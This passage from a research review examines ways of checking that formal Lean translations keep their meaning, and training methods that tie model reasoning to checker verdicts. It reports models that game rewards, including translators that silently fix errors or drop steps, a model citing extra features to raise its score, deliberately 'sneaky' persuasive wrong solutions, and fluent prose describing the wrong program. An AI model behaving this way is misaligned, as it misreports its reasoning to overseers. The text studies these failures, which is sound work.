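Mei and Douglas add two mechanical checks that need no reference. In the numerical check, a program converts the Lean statement into a calculation, picks points from the stated domain and tests whether the claim holds there. The check can miss a domain that is too narrow, or an exceptional point that the program doesn't pick. It also can't handle many statements about limits or infinite sums.

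The vacuity check looks for theorems that are trivially or vacuously true. It first tests whether a trivial command proves the statement. It also takes a finished proof, replaces the conclusion with a meaningless symbol and runs the proof through Lean again. If Lean still accepts it, the proof doesn't depend on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. This check exposed the Fresnel theorem. The second test needs a finished proof, so it cannot flag a contradiction that no prover has yet used.

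Mei and Douglas compared GPT-5.5 alone with a combination of a direct judgement, back-translation and both mechanical checks, in which a statement had to pass every test.

| Data set | Wrong statements accepted, GPT-5.5 | Wrong statements accepted, all tests | Right statements flagged, GPT-5.5 | Right statements flagged, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 28 of 289 | 5 of 289 | 17.6% | 45.1% |
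| Beyond Compilation, graduate level | 10 of 106 | 3 of 106 | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet | 26 of 204 | 14 of 204 | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The combination catches many more errors but also raises many more alarms. The special functions include past errors from the researchers' own project, so that result probably makes the method look better than it is. But some of the alarms were justified. Experts found real defects in 61 of the Beyond Compilation statements labeled "correct".

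Many of those defects were in the English, which exposes a limit of the numerical check: it tests whether a statement is true, not whether it is faithful. One English problem claims that, for a function f that is smooth in the complex sense on the unit disc and has f(0) ≠ 0, some constant C satisfies

|1 − Σₖ₌₀ᵐ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0)zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every m and every z in the disc. With f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the left side is |z| and the right side is C|z|², which is smaller when z is close to 0. The claim is false, and the Lean version copies it faithfully. Only the numerical check flagged it.

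The claim would be true if the 1 were replaced with f(z)/f(0). The faithful translation fails the numerical check, but a translation that silently made this correction would pass. So when a check fails, someone should look at the source before changing the Lean code. In Mei and Douglas's system, an agent may fix simple errors such as a wrong sign, but it logs every correction. Only a human expert can approve a statement that fails because of a misprint in the source.

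### How the Fresnel theorem fared

The table shows how each test handles the mistranslated theorem. Mei and Douglas ran the back-translation, the direct judges and the mechanical checks. The entries for phrase links and equivalence are predictions.

| Test | Notices the error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling in Lean | no | The statement is well formed |
| Translating back | no | The judge found the two English texts consistent |
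| Direct judgement | no | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both accepted it |
| Phrase links | probably, if the judge links the two orderings | "Absolute value" and "real part" clearly differ |
| Equivalence | depends on the prover | A restricted search would probably fail, but an unrestricted prover could prove both statements separately |
| Numerical check | no | The formulas are right for the intended zeros |
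| Vacuity check | yes | The proof works for any conclusion |

Mei and Douglas designed the vacuity check after a review of the proof had revealed this contradiction, so its success here is not independent evidence of its ability to detect mistranslations. It would not have detected a wrong ordering that produced no contradiction. A phrase-by-phrase comparison might have, since it does not depend on the error's consequences.

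### Two separate questions about a translated program

A developer can test a translated program by running it and the original and comparing what they do. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) have a language model solve programming problems in Rust. A tool named Aeneas translates each solution into a Lean program. A model then writes statements about the Lean program, such as "the output is never longer than the input", and a prover tries to prove or refute each one.

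Every statement refers to the Lean program, so Lean's verdict is true of that program even if Aeneas translated the Rust code badly. Ganguly and colleagues separately test whether the Lean program behaves like the Rust one. They run both on the same inputs and keep the pair only if every output matches, a method known as differential testing. Unlike the numerical check, this method compares the two versions with each other, so a bug copied faithfully into the Lean program passes the test.

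Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 (86.8%) passed every stage. The remaining 13.2% include Rust programs that failed their own tests and programs that Aeneas could not translate, so that figure is not the mistranslation rate. The inputs are limited in size, so the tests would miss a difference that appears only for larger ones. An accurate label for the Rust program would be that its Lean translation has the stated property and that the two programs agreed on all the inputs tried.

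The same model also describes each property in English, but the paper's main text reports no test of those descriptions. The verdict on the Lean statement applies to its English description only if the two have the same meaning, and differential testing does not check whether they do.

### Judging a sample again

The most direct way to test transferred labels is to check them without examining the translation. Experts judge a random sample of the labelled forms without seeing the labels or the versions that the checker judged. The share of labels they dispute is an estimate of the share that are false, whatever the cause. The audit of LeanPRM used this method, with a language model in place of the experts. The test does not detect semantic drift, because the label is still true in that case.

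The sample size depends on the error rate that the developer wants to rule out. If a share p of all labels is false, a random sample of n contains no false label with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p after a clean sample, this probability must be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If the experts do find false labels, the sample has to be larger to support the same bound.

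| Bound on the share of false labels | No false label found | One found | Two found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

At ten minutes each, judging 299 short texts takes about 50 hours. The same sample-size calculation applies when checking the tests themselves. Li and colleagues' audit accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs, which rules out an error rate above about 2.8% on pairs of that kind but does not rule out a lower one.

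Experts need to review separate samples of items labelled "correct" and "incorrect", because translation can invalidate the two labels at very different rates. The samples must also be random, because reviewing only the items that an automatic test flagged, as Mei and Douglas did to find defects in existing data sets, shows how many flags were justified but not how many errors the test missed.

Labels on the steps of a proof need more care because false labels cluster within proofs. If a sample includes all m steps of each chosen proof, and errors in the same proof have correlation r, the number of steps required grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)r. For 14-step proofs and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 7.5, so the required sample rises from 299 labels to about 2,240, taken from 160 proofs. Sampling one random step from each of 299 proofs avoids the increase, although the experts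 still have to read what comes before that step.

The experts' mistakes also limit the result. If they wrongly dispute 2% of true labels, a sample of 299 will produce about six disputes even when every label is true, so a second expert should review each dispute. False labels that the experts miss are harder to correct for. If they miss a tenth of them, a sample of 299 with no disputes supports a bound of 1.1% instead of 1%, and if they miss half, the bound is 2%.

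## Training models to translate without losing the verdict

All of these tests come after a model has written the translation. Developers can also try to train models to translate more reliably. Three methods from 2026 use different training signals for this. One rewards a translated solution for reaching the same answer as the original, one trains the model's internal states to encode the checker's verdict, and one rewards formal steps that pass a check.

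### A solver, a translator and a verifier

The first method responds to a trade-off that OpenAI researchers Kirchner, Chen and colleagues reported in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). When they trained a model only to reach right answers to school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose, but people with 45 seconds per solution became worse at telling its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. When they also trained the model to convince a small verifier, its solutions stayed readable but it got fewer answers right, a loss they call a legibility tax. They suggest that one model could solve the problem in whatever way works best, and a second could turn the solution into a readable proof.

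Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver only to get right answers, then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates the probability that a rewritten solution has the right answer. They also train the translator in a "sneaky" role, in which it receives the right answer and must write a convincing solution that ends in a wrong one. The verifier learns from these examples not to trust a solution just because it looks tidy.

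The system should have three properties:

- Faithfulness: the translation's final answer matches the solver's.
- Completeness: the verifier gives a score of 1 to every translation whose answer is right.
- Soundness: the verifier gives a score of 0 to every possible solution whose answer is wrong.

Faithfulness here concerns only the answer, so it is much weaker than preserving the meaning of the argument.

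Kim and Lee prove that these properties hold exactly when the verifier and the translator are at an equilibrium of the game, where neither can gain by changing its strategy. The verifier chooses its strategy first, anticipating the translator's best response. The theorem assumes that the verifier's loss is zero only if its score is exactly right. It also assumes that the translator's reward is always higher for fulfilling its role than for failing to, and higher for a convincing text than for an unconvincing one. The proof also allows the verifier to judge answers perfectly, which no trained model does.

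The theorem doesn't require the translation to contain any reasoning. Suppose the verifier can solve every problem itself and checks only the final answer. Then a translator that deletes the whole solution and writes "Answer: 168" is faithful, and the verifier is complete and sound. In practice the verifier is too weak to solve every problem, so checking the steps can help it. Any pressure to keep the reasoning therefore comes from the verifier's limits.

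### What the experiments measured

Kim and Lee used Llama 2, an open model from 2023, as solver and translator, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters as verifier. They trained the models on 16,000 school mathematics problems over eight rounds of the game. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary game, without a separate solver, scored 22.3%.

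The translation therefore reduced accuracy very little, but the comparison with the ordinary game favors the method. The model in that game had to write its readable solution without working the problem out first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, so they haven't shown that the system keeps the legibility that the ordinary game gained in exchange for accuracy.

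The translated answer matched the solver's in 99.8% of the test cases, so a label on the final answer would stay valid in at least that share of cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the translator's prompt states the solver's final answer and tells the translator to end with it. The translator is also trained to preserve wrong answers, since it loses reward if it corrects them. The reward in the experiments further discourages it from making a wrong solution look very convincing, which goes beyond the theorem.

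### The same answer by a different route

A translator can match the solver's answer without keeping all of its reasoning. In a sample from Kim and Lee's paper, people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The trained solver computes 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. Before training, the translator reproduced both calculations. After eight rounds of training, it wrote only the first, followed by "Answer: 168".

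The prompt required exactly the same reasoning, with no logical leaps. But the reward depends only on the answer and the verifier's score, so the translator lost reward for dropping the addition only if the verifier's score fell. The sneaky translation of the same problem also stops at 126 and gives 126 as the answer. The two texts contain the same calculations, so a reader has to do the missing step to tell which answer is right. One printed sample can't show how often this happens, although Kim and Lee observe that the translations generally became shorter during training.

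The translator can also repair a mistake. Suppose the solver had written 3 × 42 = 136 and 42 + 136 = 168, two errors that cancel. A translator that changes 136 to 126 keeps the answer and probably gets a better score from the verifier, but an expert's label "contains an error" would no longer be true of the translation. So when a solution reaches the right answer through an error, the reward encourages the translator to correct the error silently instead of translating it faithfully.

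### Reading the verdict from internal states

The second method applies its training signal to the model's internal states. An internal, or hidden, state is the long list of numbers a language model computes for each token as it processes a text. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) average these states over the tokens of a prose explanation and pass the average to a linear layer, which computes a weighted sum for each possible verdict. The layer has to predict the verdict of a checker such as Lean. They call this method verifier-coupled reasoning.

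Training minimizes the sum

text loss + λ₁ × claim loss + λ₂ × consistency loss.

The text loss is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token. The claim loss covers a short structured statement after the explanation, such as "verifies" or "fails". The consistency loss is the linear layer's error, and training adjusts both the layer and the model to reduce it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

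In the Lean experiment, each example contains a theorem, a candidate proof, a short explanation and Lean's verdict. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,000 examples. The layer's accuracy was 100% with the consistency loss and about 50%, no better than guessing, without it.

The researchers then swapped explanations so that the prose and the proof disagreed. For example, for a theorem that derives "p and q" from p and q separately, they paired a proof that Lean accepts with an explanation criticising it for proving only p. Across 200 such cases, a layer trained on the explanation's internal states gave the verdict that the explanation implied 100% of the time and the proof's real verdict 1% of the time. A layer trained on the proof's states gave the reverse result.

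The layer therefore detects the verdict the prose implies, whether or not the prose is true. The task was also easy. The researchers drew the explanations from a stock of sentences for each kind of theorem and mistake, so the layer could get a perfect score just by telling approving sentences from critical ones. The layer recovered the right verdict from the explanation's states every time, but the verdict the model wrote was right only 64.0% of the time.

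The internal states can still influence what a model writes. In a simpler artificial task, the researchers replaced the model's early states over one explanation with those from another example. The model's written claim changed to match the other example in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model trained without the consistency loss.

### Fluent descriptions of the wrong program

The code experiment shows that the internal states can encode a program's properties even when the prose describes the program incorrectly. The layer had to predict 12 properties, such as the program's running time and whether it contains a bug, from the states over an explanation. Its average accuracy, which Ananthula and Kumarappan call coupling, was 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without the consistency loss. But none of the 20 explanations they read described the program's behaviour correctly.

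A decoding problem had garbled the text in that run, so the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-2. Coupling reached 100% and the prose became fluent, but it still described other programs. For a sorting function, the structured claims correctly gave a running time proportional to n², but the accompanying prose described a function that adds up a list in a single pass, in time proportional to n. In a version of the task with three possible running times, the explanations gave the right one only about 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

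The models had learned to write this way because the training data deliberately paired programs with mismatched explanations, and the text loss trained the models to reproduce them. The experiment shows that the consistency loss failed to overcome these bad examples, but not that a model trained on matching explanations would describe the wrong program.

This happens because the consistency loss is low whenever the layer can read the verdict from the internal states, whatever words the model produces. Each state in GPT-2 has 768 numbers, so the model can store the verdict in some of them and still use the rest to predict the words of an unrelated explanation. Raising the weight of the consistency loss from 1 to 10,000 made no difference. The layer was almost perfect after the first pass through the data, so its loss was close to zero and provided little training signal even when multiplied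 by 10,000.

Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that a loss on internal states cannot influence what the model generates. Their Lean results suggest a narrower conclusion. When they trained the layer on the proof's states, the share of correct verdicts in the model's output rose from 52.5% to 91.5%. In that experiment the text loss also rewarded the correct verdict, so information in the internal states helped the model write it, whereas in the code experiment the text loss rewarded something else. Better internal states seem to improve the text only if another part of the training rewards using them. Ananthula and Kumarappan recommend rewarding the generated text itself when a checker confirms it.

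### Rewarding steps that pass a check

In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) reward part of the model's output directly. Their method, PRoSFI, trains a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that supply a formula alongside the English for every premise and possible answer. The model reasons in prose and also writes a structured version of its steps. Each step lists the premises or earlier steps it uses, the rule it applies and its conclusion, written as a formula.

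The task in one puzzle is to decide whether it is true that Hattie does not gain community respect. The trained model's structured steps, translated back into English, are these.

| Step | What it uses | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hattie has moral courage. Everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles. | Hattie stands up for her principles. |
| 2 | Step 1. If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect. | It is false that Hattie does not gain community respect. |

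A program turns each step into a small problem for Lean or a logic solver, which checks whether the conclusion follows from the step's premises. This requires much less of the model than writing a complete Lean proof, because it supplies only the formulas and the solver does the proving.

A response earns the full reward of 1 only if the answer is right and every step passes verification. A right answer with a failed step earns 0.3, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1.

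The table shows results on the hard puzzles and on an even harder set that the researchers generated separately. "Sound" means the answer was right and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the reasoning valid.

| What training rewarded | Hard: right answer | Hard: sound | Extra hard: right answer | Extra hard: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 91.31% | 21.97% | 86.96% | 11.87% |
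| Complete Lean proofs | 92.29% | 33.11% | 83.15% | 10.45% |
| Structured steps (PRoSFI) | 92.97% | 76.07% | 91.94% | 56.10% |

All three methods produced right answers on most puzzles, but only PRoSFI made sound reasoning common. It also helped on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With eight people, one more than in training, 80.94% of solutions were sound under PRoSFI, compared with 47.94% when training rewarded only the answer.

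The figures depend on the judge, which the researchers checked by hand on only 20 outputs. They found it accurate on the ten from the model trained on answers and slightly too strict on the ten from PRoSFI. Five of the ten PRoSFI outputs did contain an invalid deduction.

### What ties the prose to the structured steps

Chen and colleagues describe each structured step as the counterpart of a prose explanation. But in their prompt and printed example, the model writes all of its prose first and then a separate list of structured steps. The reward program reads only the list. Unlike LeanPRM's labelling procedure, PRoSFI's reward does not compare the prose with the formal steps.

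In the puzzle about Hattie, a model could write in its prose that she stands up for her principles because her friend Candy does. If the structured list still cites the right premises, the response earns the full reward. If the list copies the bad reason, the step fails and the response earns at most 0.3. Like the decoupled game, PRoSFI rewards a model for silently correcting its own prose. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a full reward doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because the extracted formulas may not cover all of it.

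The prose and the list are still linked in two weaker ways. The model writes the list after the prose, so clear reasoning in the prose makes a correct list easier to write. Training also reinforces the whole response, including the prose that came before a successful list. Both links would tend to improve the prose, which is consistent with the higher soundness scores, but it isn't clear whether the judge scored the prose, the list or both.

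The puzzle supplies formulas for the premises, so the model can't earn reward by changing an assumption, a common fault in the Lean translations described earlier. An ordinary argument comes without formulas, so a model would have to formalize the premises itself and could choose formulas that make its steps pass.

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents PROOF-R1, a later system that scores each structured step separately. A conclusion that fails the check can't support later steps, and a step earns full credit only if it uses the rule it names. Credit for a right answer goes only to the steps the answer depends on. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, 94.4% of steps passed both the logic and rule checks, compared with 89.3% for the best of the other methods, which included PRoSFI.

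PROOF-R1 applies these rewards only to the words of the structured steps, not to the free-form analysis before them. It therefore doesn't verify the prose either, but it avoids reinforcing a false explanation just because a correct step follows it. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, also from 2026, likewise has a model write prose and then formal reasoning, and an interpreter checks the formal part.

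### The answer, the internal state or the structured step

Each method improves what its training signal measures and leaves something else free to be wrong.

| Method | What the training signal measures | What can be false without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled game | The final answer and the verifier's score | A step whose fault the verifier overlooks |
| Verifier-coupled reasoning | Internal states over the prose | The prose |
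| PRoSFI | The final answer and the structured steps | The prose before the structured steps |

The decoupled game is suited to labels on answers, and PRoSFI to labels on the structured steps. A developer who copies either label to the prose reasoning still has to test whether the prose matches what was labeled. The consistency loss doesn't by itself support a label on any text, because the layer's prediction is only as reliable as the prose it takes as input.

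These methods differ in their models and tasks, so we can't tell from their scores which signal works best. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares signals more directly by changing only the reward. The model it trains explains why a software policy allowed or blocked an action. The policy depends on ten features of the situation, so a program can list exactly which ones account for each decision and compare them with the features the explanation cites. Before training, the explanations scored 0.731 out of 1 on this comparison.

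| What training rewarded | Score for the cited reasons after training |
|---|---|
| The decision only | 0.714 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.667 |
| Citing the right features and no others | 0.871 |

Rewarding only the decision taught the model almost nothing about reasons. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so in 137 of 150 training steps all of its attempts earned the same reward and it had nothing to learn from. The second reward did more harm because it didn't penalize irrelevant features. The model learned to cite extra ones, in one case eight when three accounted for the decision, and its explanations still scored 0.940 on that reward's own measure.

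A reward computed from the text can therefore improve it, if the check covers everything the label is supposed to mean. Arunkumar and colleagues could build an exact check because their policies have only 124,416 possible situations. But there is no comparable list of the valid ways to express a proof in prose.

A translator's reward would also have to favour keeping the mistakes in the original reasoning. A developer could use pairs like those in FaithformBench and reward the translator when Lean proves its version of the sound step and refutes its version of the altered one. This would penalise silent correction, but the extreme translator described earlier, which writes only "0 = 0" or "0 = 1", would also earn the full reward. The developer would have to add a test of meaning to rule that out, and training would then push the translator towards whatever translation errors the test does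 not detect.
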